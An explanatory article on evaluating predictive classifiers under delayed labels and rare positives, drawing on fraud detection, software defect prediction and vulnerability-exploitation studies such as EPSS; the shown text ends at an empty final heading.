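# Evaluating predictive models when labels arrive late and positive cases are rare

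## The problem: rare outcomes that are confirmed late

A predictive classifier gives each new case a score for how likely some event is. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent card payments, lenders to identify loans that may default, software teams to find code changes that will cause defects, and security teams to identify vulnerabilities that attackers may exploit. In all these uses, the event is rare, so most cases are negative, and the true outcome is known only days, months or years after scoring. Both facts make it hard to measure how good a model is, and a common way of preparing the test data makes the model perform better in tests than in use, sometimes by a wide margin.

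A positive case is one in which the event being predicted happens. Every other case is negative. The label records whether a case is positive or negative, and it can be wrong or missing for a long time.

### Two examples: card fraud and software defects

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with an industrial partner on more than 75 million online card transactions, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In the system they describe, a model ranks the day's authorised payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. The calls give quick labels, but only for a small fraction of the day's payments. For the rest, the bank waits to see whether cardholders notice and dispute a charge, and disputes take further time to process. If nobody disputes a payment within a set number of days, the bank counts it as genuine. Most labels therefore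 arrive late, for example after a month.

Software defects are less rare but take much longer to find. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, studies models that predict whether a code change introduces a defect as soon as a developer commits it. In the ten open-source projects studied, between 17% and 28% of changes introduced a defect. Finding a defect took from 1 day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years), and the median for each project ranged from 15 to 416.5 days. A team can't wait eleven years to label a change clean, so it has to choose a waiting time, the period after which it counts an unconfirmed case as negative.

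Labels of this kind depend on when they are assigned. Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, give an example from the Apache project BookKeeper. Someone who labelled its code after release 8 would mark the file BookieProtocol.java as clean in releases 7 and 8. Someone who labelled it after release 11 would mark the same file as defective in both releases, because a hidden bug had been found in the meantime. A late discovery can change a label only from clean to defective.

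### Delay and drift

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome; much of the literature calls it verification latency. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, write it as

Δ = t_label − t_arrival,

where t_arrival is the moment the case appears and t_label the moment its label does. Fraud labels wait on chargebacks (the reversal of a disputed payment) and clinical labels on follow-up visits. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, distinguish immediate labels (Δ = 0) from delayed ones, and add a limiting case in which the label never comes at all. The delay need not be a constant. In the defect data it varies by a factor of thousands.

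Delay matters more when there is concept drift, a change over time in how features (the facts about a case that the model takes as input) relate to outcomes. Fraudsters replace tricks that banks have learned to catch, so a pattern that meant fraud in spring may mean little by autumn. Awad and Sengar call this real drift, and they use virtual drift for a change in the mix of incoming cases that leaves the relationship intact. Some researchers, including Cabral and colleagues, also count a change in the share of positives as concept drift. In Camel, one of their ten projects, the share of defect-inducing changes started at around 40% and ended below 10%. It is safer to keep that kind of change separate from drift in the narrow sense, because a model can continue to rank cases well while the number of positives falls.

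Drift and delay make each other worse. The labels that would reveal a new pattern have not arrived yet, so a model trained on confirmed cases always learns from somewhat old data.

### A running example and the usual measures

Suppose a model scores 100,000 cases a month and 1,000 of them turn out to be positive. The base rate, meaning the share of positive cases among all cases the model meets in use, is 1%. The user sets a threshold and the model flags every case that scores above it. At this threshold it flags 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, which gives 800 true alarms and 4,950 false ones. A confusion matrix lays out the four possible results:

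| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Negative | 4,950 false positives | 94,050 true negatives | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The basic measures are all calculated from these cells. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists the formulas.

- **Recall** is the share of positive cases that the model flags: 800 / 1,000, or 80%.
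- **False-positive rate** is the share of negative cases that it flags: 4,950 / 99,000, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 800 / 5,750, or 13.9%. About six alarms in seven are false. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.24. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so the high recall does little to lift it.

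Each of these numbers applies to one threshold. Two other common measures cover all thresholds and depend only on how the model ranks the cases. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The running example is one point on this curve, with a false-positive rate of 5% and recall of 80%. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, whatever the base rate.

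PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking again scores 1, but a random ranking scores about the base rate, P / (P + N), with P positives and N negatives. In the example that is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for ROC AUC. A PR-AUC of 0.30 would be thirty times the chance level here, though it would look low to someone used to ROC AUC.

Neither area measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 10,000 cases a probability of 2%, about 200 of them turn out positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached a ROC AUC of 0.91 on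 their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ROC AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But surgeons who followed the new probabilities would hold back from advanced surgery even in the women at the highest risk.

### The common recipe

A developer who sets out to build such a model usually has a few thousand confirmed positives, scattered over years of records, and an enormous number of negatives. Many developers then proceed like this:

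1. Collect every confirmed positive case from several years.
2. Draw an equal number of negative cases at random.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it at random into a training set and a test set, often 80% and 20%.
4. Train on the larger part, then compute accuracy (the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly), precision, recall, F1 or ROC AUC on the smaller part and report the result.

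Three years of data in the running example would include 36,000 positives and 3,564,000 negatives. The developer keeps all the positives and about one in 99 negatives, for a total of 72,000 cases. Of these, 57,600 go into the training set and 14,400 into the test set, and each set is about half positive.

The pool is a balanced dataset, with about as many positives as negatives. Resampling means changing the class ratio by dropping cases, repeating them or synthesising new ones. A random split divides the data into training and test sets without regard to date.

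One good reason for working this way is the cost of data. Epidemiologists have long used case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who do not. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) recommended the same design to political scientists. Their data on war had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher who collects data on all the pairs at war and a small random sample of the pairs at peace can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection and lose little information.

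This follows from how logistic regression works, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The amount by which a case reduces uncertainty about the weights grows with π(1 − π), where π is the probability the model assigns to that case. An ordinary pair of countries at peace, with π = 0.005, contributes a factor of about 0.005. If the model has any explanatory power, pairs that went to war tend to have a higher π, and at π = 0.2 the factor is 0.16, about thirty times as large. Adding one more war to the data therefore reduces the uncertainty far more than adding one more year of peace between Burkina Faso and St. Lucia.

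According to King and Zeng, the design requires the researcher to correct the estimates afterwards, because the sample no longer has the population's share of wars. The researcher must also draw positives and negatives from comparable sources. They warn against a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy subjects from the whole US population, because the two groups differ in how readily they see a doctor as well as in the disease.

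Speed is another reason to train on only some of the genuine payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used random forests, models that pool the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. They trained each tree on all the frauds in the training data and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. This kept training times reasonably low on a stream of tens of millions of payments. It also discarded genuine payments that might have been useful, but using a different random sample for each tree reduced the loss.

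The reason textbooks stress most for rebalancing is that many learning algorithms neglect the rare class. In the running example, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, while the model that catches 800 of the 1,000 positives is right only 94.85% of the time. An algorithm that only minimises its number of errors will select the model that flags nothing. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes always predicting the majority class as a known outcome under extreme imbalance. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, present rebalancing as one of four families of remedy. Its simplest versions need no change to the algorithm. The developer either duplicates random positives, at some risk that the model memorises them, or discards random negatives.

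Rebalancing the classes has become routine in defect prediction. Cabral and colleagues cite earlier work that randomly dropped clean changes until the classes were equal, and another team's finding that resampling generally improved F1. But the class ratio is only part of the difficulty. Awad and Sengar point out that a moderately imbalanced problem whose positives look just like its negatives can be harder than a severely imbalanced one whose positives are easy to distinguish.

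All of these are reasons to balance the training data. Dal Pozzolo's team balanced only the samples used to train the trees, and still used the finished classifier to rank each day's full set of payments. The common practice is to balance the data before splitting it, which also balances the test set without anyone having chosen to do so.

### The question an evaluation should answer

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how it will perform next month. They can use past records to estimate how it would have performed on the cases it would have received then, using only what was known at the time.

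"The cases it would have met" means every case in the stream. In the running example, that is all 100,000 cases in a month, including the tens of thousands of routine negatives that a balanced sample leaves out.

Establishing what was known at the time is the harder part. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on 1 June and treats payments as genuine after a month without a dispute. On that day it has its investigators' findings up to the end of May and the disputes cardholders have already filed. It has default "genuine" labels only for payments made before about 1 May, so most payments from May have no label yet. A random split of several years of records ignores these limits. It can put a fraud from July into the training set and a payment from March into the test set, and it gives every case the label now in the bank's files.

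Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, call it essential to respect the order in which cases arose. Otherwise the evaluation suffers from leakage, meaning the model benefits from information it could not have had at the time. Keeping the cases in order is not enough if the evaluation supplies their labels too early. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that most fraud-detection papers assume the label of every payment is available promptly, for example daily. The standard test-then-train procedure in data-stream research makes a similar assumption, since it scores a prediction and then immediately trains on the true answer. Cabral and colleagues say that ignoring the delay in their own field leads to invalid studies and over-optimistic estimates of performance.

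An evaluator with dated records can avoid this by picking a past date, hiding everything people learned after it, training the model on what remains, and scoring the cases that came next. The evaluator looks at the later records only after scoring, to see which of those cases turned out positive.

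## How far a score can fall: predicting which vulnerabilities are exploited

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. Each published vulnerability gets an identifier in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and is itself known as a CVE. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to each entry, including a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Attackers never exploit most CVEs, and no company can patch them all at once, so a model that identified the dangerous ones early would save a lot of work. Researchers who tested such models on balanced data reported accuracies above 80%. When another team repeated the tests with more realistic choices, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.05.

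### High scores on balanced data

*Beyond Heuristics* (2010), by Bozorgi, Saul and colleagues, was an early attempt to predict whether and how soon a vulnerability would be exploited. They trained classifiers on the text, time stamps and cross-references in public reports of 13,765 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1991 and 2007. Accuracy was close to 90% on a balanced sample. It settled near 85% when they simulated live use by repeatedly retraining on everything disclosed up to a given date. These figures come from *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017), in which Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues review and critique the earlier work.

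The five-point loss in the simulated test is less reassuring than it looks, because Bozorgi and colleagues had labelled 73% of their vulnerabilities as exploited. They counted even private or merely rumoured exploits. In a survey of popular Microsoft and Adobe products, attackers had exploited 15% of the known vulnerabilities, and in a sample from 2014 the share with real-world exploits was 1.3%. If the simulated test kept the 73% share, a model that always predicted "exploited" would have been right that often.

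Many of the model's most influential inputs would also have been unavailable in live use. Bullough and colleagues give the general example of the time between a record's creation and its later edits, which nobody knows on the day of disclosure.

Edkrantz and Said followed in 2015 with *Predicting Cyber Vulnerability Exploits with Machine Learning*. They used 55,914 vulnerabilities from 2005 to 2014, of which 27% had an entry in the Exploit Database, a public archive of attack code. They split the data at random, and their best classifier reached 83% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would get 50%. Both teams' models therefore had some predictive power, but it was unclear how much of it a security team could have used.

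### Changing one choice at a time

Bullough and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, collected 38,129 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2015. They labelled a vulnerability as exploited if the Exploit Database held a proof of concept for it (code that demonstrates the attack). An official list linked only 2,319 CVEs to the database. They checked every database entry for a CVE number and found 19,864 CVEs, of which 6,470 fell in their study period, so 17% of their cases were positive.

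Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and flags a case whose total passes a threshold. The features came from the text, severity metrics, affected products and references in the NVD entry. They deleted references to exploit archives because a link to an exploit would have revealed the answer. They varied the class ratio, the split and the choice of cases in separate experiments.

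| What they varied | Setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives, with a random split | 50% | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| | 17% | 0.904 | 0.743 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| | 3% | 0.968 | 0.566 | 0.362 | 0.442 |
| Split | Random | 0.904 | 0.742 | 0.651 | 0.693 |
| | By date | 0.902 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.394 |
| | Sliding window | 0.874 | 0.553 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
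| Cases included, with a split by date | All | 0.909 | 0.519 | 0.334 | 0.406 |
| | Positives dropped at random | 0.959 | 0.458 | 0.105 | 0.170 |
| | Already exploited cases removed | 0.956 | 0.171 | 0.027 | 0.046 |

As positives became rarer, F1 roughly halved while accuracy rose. At 3% positives, the model's accuracy of 0.968 is about what a model would get by never predicting an exploit.

For the split by date, the team trained the model on everything disclosed before 1 January 2015 and tested it on the rest, about 18% of the data. A random split of the same size had let the model learn from vulnerabilities disclosed later than those in the test set. F1 fell from 0.693 on the random split to 0.394 on the split by date, while accuracy hardly changed. The team also tried a sliding window, training on the first year, testing on the next six months, adding those months to the training data,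 and repeating. This gave an F1 of 0.558. Regular retraining probably helped, but the test cases also differed, because the sliding window covers several years of disclosures and the single split by date covers only 2015.

### Removing cases whose outcome is already known

The score was lowest when the evaluation took into account whether anyone could already have known the outcome on the day of the prediction, a check that the recipe doesn't include. Most of the exploited vulnerabilities in the data had a published exploit by the time they appeared in the NVD. This is possible because a CVE number can exist before its NVD entry. For a flaw in a WordPress audio plugin, the number was reserved on 7 June 2015, an exploit citing it appeared on 12 June, and the NVD entry followed on 17 June.

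A security team can find such a case by searching the archive, so it doesn't need a model for it. Bullough and colleagues calculated that a plain search would have found 59.3% of the positives in the test set with no false alarms. That gives an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.41 for their trained model.

Outside security, a bank likewise should not credit its fraud model for flagging a payment that the cardholder had already disputed, and a lender should not credit its model for predicting default on a loan already in default. An evaluator should remove such cases from the test set, or at least report them separately and compare the model with a simple lookup of known cases.

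When the team removed the vulnerabilities with earlier exploits, F1 fell from 0.406 to 0.046 and the model found 2.7% of the remaining positives. Removing positives also makes the class rarer, so they ran a control in which they dropped positives at random until the ratio matched. F1 in the control was 0.170, so rarity accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. Removing the already exploited vulnerabilities instead of random positives accounts for the rest, a drop of almost three-quarters from 0.170 to 0.046.

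### How far to trust these numbers

The direction of these results is convincing, but their sizes are less certain.

The class-ratio experiment changed the training and test sets together. A developer who follows the recipe would instead train and test on balanced data, then deploy the same model where positives are rare. The balanced model's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 16% of negatives. If it kept the same recall and false-positive rate on data with 3% positives, its precision would be about 14% and its F1 about 0.24, well below the 0.442 that the team measured after retraining. The experiment therefore probably understates how far an unchanged model's score would fall. However, if the team reached 3% by discarding positives, it had only about 980 exploited cases left in total, instead of 6,470, and the smaller number of examples to learn from may account for some of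 the measured fall.

The dated test set also had a smaller share of positives than the random one, 9.3% against 16.7%. Bullough and colleagues argue that this cannot explain most of the drop, and a simple calculation supports this. If the random-split model's recall and false-positive rate stayed fixed, moving to 9.3% positives would lower F1 from 0.69 to about 0.62, roughly a quarter of the fall. The smaller share of positives would also leave recall unchanged, but recall fell from 0.651 to 0.342.

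Some of the missing positives may only have been late. The team cites the exploit archive as of May 2016, so an exploit had about five months to appear for a vulnerability from December 2015 and more than six years for one from 2009. The training labels had the opposite problem, because a vulnerability counted as exploited if the archive held any exploit for it. A training case from 2014 could therefore carry a label that nobody knew at the start of 2015.

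The F1 score of 0.046 is based on very few cases. The published shares imply that about 260 positives remained in the test set and that the model raised about 41 alarms, seven of them correct. That is one correct alarm in six, about four times the rate expected from picking at random. Flagging every vulnerability would have given a higher F1, about 0.08, so a badly placed threshold partly explains the low score. The team described performance on this test as "not much better than guessing", which is fair for recall but somewhat harsh for precision.

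Published exploit code is also a poor stand-in for attacks. Many proofs of concept are never used against anyone, and attackers keep some of their tools private. The dates are also doubtful. The archive's entry for one exploit is dated November 2008 but refers to a CVE that the NVD published on December 31, 2014. Someone may have added that reference years later, in which case a search at disclosure would have found nothing. The team acknowledged that removing all such cases might be too aggressive.

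### Later models built for the day of disclosure

In *Data Modelling for Predicting Exploits*, Reinthal, Filippakis and Almgren (2018) also split the data by date and left out vulnerabilities that had exploits before disclosure. They used the NVD's change log to rebuild each entry roughly as it stood eight days after publication, and added online discussion of the flaw. Their model used gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The F1 was 0.511 with the split by date and 0.682 with a random split of the same data.

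That is far better than 0.046 on a similar task, and it has similar uncertainties. Only 87 of the 5,105 vulnerabilities in the test set (1.7%) were positives, and the model found about 40 of them. Reinthal and colleagues reported the highest F1 across all thresholds, but a user could not have known in advance which threshold would produce it. The amount of text may also leak the outcome, because they stopped collecting text about an exploited vulnerability on the day of the exploit, but stopped after a fixed period for the others. In live use, no one would know which rule to apply.

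The two teams also disagree about online discussion. Bullough and colleagues found that the text of tweets did no better than the NVD's summary. Reinthal and colleagues found that web discussion lowered performance when they collected it over a long period and raised it when they stopped collecting it early.

*Early and Realistic Exploitability Prediction of Just-Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Sellitto and colleagues, 2024) is stricter about inputs, using only the initial description and the online discussions linked from it. Analysts often add the severity score and other details days or weeks after disclosure; one CVE from 2020 got its score after ten days. The team simulated deploying their models at a series of past dates, and labelled a training case as exploitable only if its exploit had appeared before the test period. They also discarded recent vulnerabilities with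 no exploit yet, since too little time had passed to call them negative.

Iannone and colleagues tried 72 combinations of learning algorithm, text representation and class balancing. A logistic regression had the best trade-off, with a weighted F-measure (a version of F1) of 0.49. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.36. The team also tested five language models without further training. These predicted "not exploitable" for almost every vulnerability, but they are much older than today's models. Like the two teams before them, Iannone and colleagues took their labels from the Exploit Database.

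Expected Exploitability, a measure from a 2022 paper, deals with a different weakness in the labels. It is based on a chapter of Suciu's dissertation *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (2021). The system aims to predict whether anyone will develop a working exploit, and it updates its estimate as write-ups, proofs of concept and social media posts appear. Suciu was concerned that sources of exploit evidence miss some kinds of vulnerability more than others. A model trained on such labels learns to treat the poorly covered kinds as safe, and a test set with the same gaps scores this mistake as correct. Neither a dated split nor a realistic class ratio would reveal the problem. Suciu's training method tries to correct for this bias.

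### EPSS and the move to observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free public service that estimates daily how likely each published CVE is to be exploited within the next 30 days. A working group at FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, oversees it. Its labels come from network sensors and decoy systems that record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

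*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest account of how the developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) test it, and covers the third version. They trained the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022 and left a gap of a month. They then scored all published CVEs as they stood on 1 December 2022 and counted the exploitation activity that sensors recorded up to 30 December. They did not balance the test set, in which almost 8,000 of about 192,000 CVEs saw activity that month, a base rate of about 4%.

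The model's PR-AUC was 0.7795, compared with 0.051 for the CVSS severity score and about 0.04 for chance. Jacobs and colleagues chose a probability threshold of 0.36, at which the model flagged 3.5% of CVEs with a precision of 78.5%, a recall of 67.8% and an F1 of 0.728.

This evaluation tests the model on later data than it was trained on and keeps the real class ratio, yet its F1 is close to what Bullough and colleagues got from a random split. One reason is better data, and another is that EPSS has an easier prediction task, because attacks on a vulnerability tend to continue. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), only a small share of the vulnerabilities attacked in any given month are being attacked for the first time. A CVE that attackers have used for years counts as a positive in the EPSS test if they use it again in December.

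That definition is reasonable for someone deciding what to patch, since an old flaw under continuing attack is still dangerous. But it means the score mostly measures how well the model identifies continuing attacks. The paper compares EPSS with its earlier versions, severity scores and lists of known exploits. A list of the CVEs that attackers exploited the month before would be a tougher benchmark.

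The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, the company behind the model, reports a score of 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, against 0.514 for v4 and about 0.025 for a random guess. The announcement does not name the metric, but the description fits PR-AUC. If so, about 2.5% of CVEs were positive. The announcement also does not give the training dates or explain how the company treated vulnerabilities already under attack. The sources of exploitation data and the base rate have both changed since 2022, so the lower figures do not show that EPSS has become worse.

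Two outside studies come closer to testing whether EPSS predicts new exploitation. Both use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, Parla (2024) looked at 250 CVEs that entered the catalogue after the release of EPSS v3. Just before listing, more than two-thirds had scores below 0.36. Among the most severe CVEs, EPSS did much better on older ones, partly because some had been exploited long before they were listed. For example, a flaw in Apache Flink had a score of 0.9 for over a year before CISA listed it in May 2024, but attackers had been using it since 2020. Parla looked only at listed vulnerabilities, so the study can't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused.

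Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, included the negatives. For each CVE published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, they took the EPSS v4 score 30 days after publication and excluded the CVE if it was already in KEV. They counted a CVE as positive if it was added to KEV in the following 180 days, which gave 40 positives. The exclusion had removed another 92 CVEs. If they had kept those, about 70% of the positives could have been found by looking them up in KEV on the day they were scored.

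A team that examined the top 5% of CVEs by EPSS score would have caught 16 of the 40 that later entered KEV. The top 5% by CVSS would have included five, and a random 5% would include two on average. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, too few cases to tell which ranking is better. Even in 2025, fewer than 1% of the CVEs on the EPSS list later entered KEV. The test puts EPSS at a disadvantage because EPSS predicts a different event from a KEV listing within 180 days. But the test may also favor EPSS, since sensors could have recorded attacks on some CVEs before KEV listed them.

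### The base rate depends on the definition

In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported an estimate by the security firm VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. That is a sensible current figure for real attacks, but the studies above used very different ones.

| What counts as positive | Source | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An available, private or rumoured exploit, 1991–2007 | Bozorgi and colleagues | 73% |
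| Exploit code in a public archive, 2005–2014 | Edkrantz and Said | 27% |
| Exploit code in a public archive, 2009–2015 | Bullough and colleagues | 17% |
| Any recorded attack attempt up to May 2024 | Cyentia Institute | about 6% |
| An attack attempt in December 2022 | Jacobs and colleagues | about 4% |
| Exploitation by attackers, 2026 | VulnCheck, via Clubic | about 1.4% |
| A new KEV listing, 31 to 210 days after publication | Martinuz and Ceravolo | 0.07–0.10% |

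The base rate falls by a factor of at least 700 from the top row to the bottom, mostly because the event being predicted changes. Precision and F1 scores from different rows can't be compared, even if both papers describe their task as predicting exploitation.

### Whether the models are useful

Bullough and colleagues concluded that models built only on NVD entries and social media were unlikely to be useful in practice, and suggested that private data on vulnerabilities and exploits might do better. EPSS took roughly that approach, and it has proved useful for deciding what to patch across a whole backlog. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) compares it with the common policy of patching every CVE with a severity of 7 or more. That policy covers about three-quarters of the CVEs that attackers use in the next 30 days, but requires patching half of all CVEs. EPSS reaches about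 the same coverage by flagging 6% of CVEs, and attackers use 47% of those. These figures come from the company that makes EPSS, but the reduction in patching is so large that it would still be substantial if they were quite optimistic.

For newly disclosed vulnerabilities that nobody has yet attacked, the pessimism was only partly wrong. The 0.511 from Reinthal and colleagues and the 16 out of 40 in 2025 are both much better than chance, so a team that can examine only a few new CVEs gains by starting at the top of the ranking. Ignoring the rest would still be unsafe, because 24 of the 40 vulnerabilities that later entered KEV were outside the top 5%.

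## Fix the prediction date, the outcome period and the waiting time

The vulnerability studies are hard to compare partly because they count different events over different periods. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down, before collecting any data, when the model makes its predictions, how long afterwards an event still counts, and when to read the labels.

### What to write down

The prediction date is when the model scores a case. Every input and training label must have existed by then. For a vulnerability, "eight days after publication, using the entry as it stood that day" is precise enough for someone else to check. "At disclosure" is too vague, because analysts may add the severity score days or weeks later.

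The outcome period is the time after the prediction date in which the event must happen for the case to count as positive. If a lender chooses twelve months, a loan that defaults in month fourteen is correctly labelled negative, because the prediction covered only the first twelve.

The waiting time, counted from the prediction date, has to cover the outcome period and also the time people need to find out what happened. How it divides between the two depends on the field:

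| Event | Outcome period | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|
| A card payment is fraudulent | None, because the fraud happens with the payment | The cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it |
| A borrower defaults within 12 months | 12 months | Very little, because the lender sees missed payments in its own books |
| A code change introduces a defect | None, because the defect is there from the start | Someone has to run into the bug, fix it and trace it back to the change |
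| Attackers exploit a vulnerability within 30 days | 30 days | A sensor or an analyst has to recognise the attack |

Fraud and defects exist from the first day, but finding them takes time. A team that counts only the defects found within six months is therefore predicting whether someone will find a defect in that period, not whether one exists. That may be what the team wants, but Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) found that a six-month period, combined with the usual automatic method of tracing bugs to files, labels some clean files as defective and misses some defective ones.

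Every case also needs the same length of follow-up. If an evaluator reads all labels on 31 December, a case from January has had eleven months to turn positive, but a case from late November has had only one. The base rate then appears to fall during the year even if the true rate is constant. The evaluator can correct this by counting only confirmations that arrive within the same number of days for every case, and leaving out cases that haven't yet been followed for that long.

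A test set that leaves out cases younger than the waiting time must also leave out the positives among them, even those already confirmed. Last week's negatives don't have labels yet, so keeping last week's confirmed frauds would make the newest part of the test set all positives.

### What an early reading does to the scores

In the running example, the model flags 5,750 cases a month, including 800 of the 1,000 positives. Suppose the evaluator reads the labels after 60 days, when only 600 of the positives have been confirmed. The model flagged 540 of those 600 and 260 of the other 400. The evaluator counts all 400 unconfirmed positives as negatives.

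| | Measured after 60 days | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 600 | 1,000 |
| Positives that the model flagged | 540 | 800 |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | 9.4% | 13.9% |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The same delay makes recall look better than it is and precision look worse. Two quantities determine how large the errors are. Let c be the share of all positives confirmed by the reading date, here 600 / 1,000 = 60%, and let c_f be the share of *flagged* positives confirmed by then, here 540 / 800 = 67.5%. If the confirmed labels are correct, then

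measured precision = true precision × c_f

measured recall = true recall × c_f / c.

Because c_f cannot exceed 1, missing confirmations can only lower measured precision, but they can raise or lower measured recall. Recall rises in the example because people confirmed the positives that the model caught sooner than those it missed. This is plausible when a crude fraud is obvious to both the model and the cardholder. Measured recall would also rise if staff investigated flagged cases first, because the positives among them would then be confirmed sooner.

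A model that is good at subtle fraud would have the opposite problem. A second model might also flag 5,750 cases and catch 800 positives, but with only 420 of them among the 600 confirmed early. After 60 days, its recall would appear to be 70% and its precision 7.3%. An evaluator comparing the two models then would pick the first with some confidence, although they are equally good.

### Choosing the waiting time from old cases

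The evaluator can estimate how long confirmation takes from positives old enough that hardly any more will turn up. For each of them, subtract the prediction date from the date of confirmation. Then plot the share confirmed against the number of days elapsed. Old months in the running example might give these points on the curve:

| Days since the prediction | Share of positives confirmed |
|---|---|
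| 30 | 35% |
| 60 | 60% |
| 90 | 71% |
| 180 | 87% |
| 365 | 96% |
| 730 | 99% |

Waiting 60 days would leave 40% of the positives labeled as negatives. After a year only 4% are still mislabeled, and if the model flags them as often as it flags the other positives, measured precision is 13.4% instead of 13.9%. Waiting a second year would identify another 3% of the positives but make the newest usable test month a year older. That isn't worthwhile for a fraud model whose targets change every few months, though it might be for a model of something more stable, so the right percentage to wait for depends on the use.

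Old cases are essential for this plot. A case from 60 days ago can't show a delay of more than 60 days. If an evaluator drew the curve from such cases, every known positive would have been confirmed within 60 days, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that waiting 60 days is enough.

A strict waiting time can exclude a lot of data. Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, wanted near-certain labels for code changes in 13 open-source projects. They calculated how long it took for 99% of each project's known defect-inducing changes to be discovered, and discarded every change more recent than that. This left between 28% and 75% of the changes, depending on the project. Even these figures are a little optimistic, because nobody can tell from a project's four-year history how many of its defects will take ten years to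 find.

One curve may also hide large differences between kinds of case. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in online advertising, where the event is a conversion, meaning a purchase or other action after a click. The delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time. The evaluator can usefully draw separate curves for the main types of case and for different years. The evaluator should also score old cases with the current model and compare the curve for flagged positives with the curve for missed ones, because the gap between them distorts recall.

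### Training labels and test labels

An evaluator who simulates a past prediction needs two labels for many cases. The training label records what people knew on the prediction date, and the test label records what they know now. For a prediction made just after release 8 of BookKeeper, the file BookieProtocol.java would have the training label "clean" and the test label "defective".

Given a prediction date T, the training labels follow from the confirmation dates:

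- A case is positive if someone had confirmed it by T.
- A case is negative if it was unconfirmed at T and already older than the waiting time.
- A case stays out of the training data if it was unconfirmed and younger than that.

Some training examples will be wrongly labelled negative, and the evaluator should leave those labels uncorrected because the live model would have learned from the same errors. The waiting time can be shorter for training than for testing. A shorter wait gives the model more recent examples but also more positives mislabelled as negatives, and the evaluator can try several values to see which works best.

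Researchers disagree about which vulnerabilities the test labels should include. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, 2025) object to testing on everything known today, because developers would not have had that information at the time. They train on what was known at the end of a year and test on the vulnerabilities that became known during the next. Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*) label each test release using only the vulnerabilities published before its release date. Under that rule, correctly flagging a file with an undiscovered vulnerability counts as a false alarm, although finding such files is the most useful thing the model can do.

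The fullest labels available are better for judging how good a model is. Hindsight in the test labels does no harm, because the model never sees them. Labels limited to what was known at an earlier date show only what score a team would have calculated then.

### How much hindsight can add to a score

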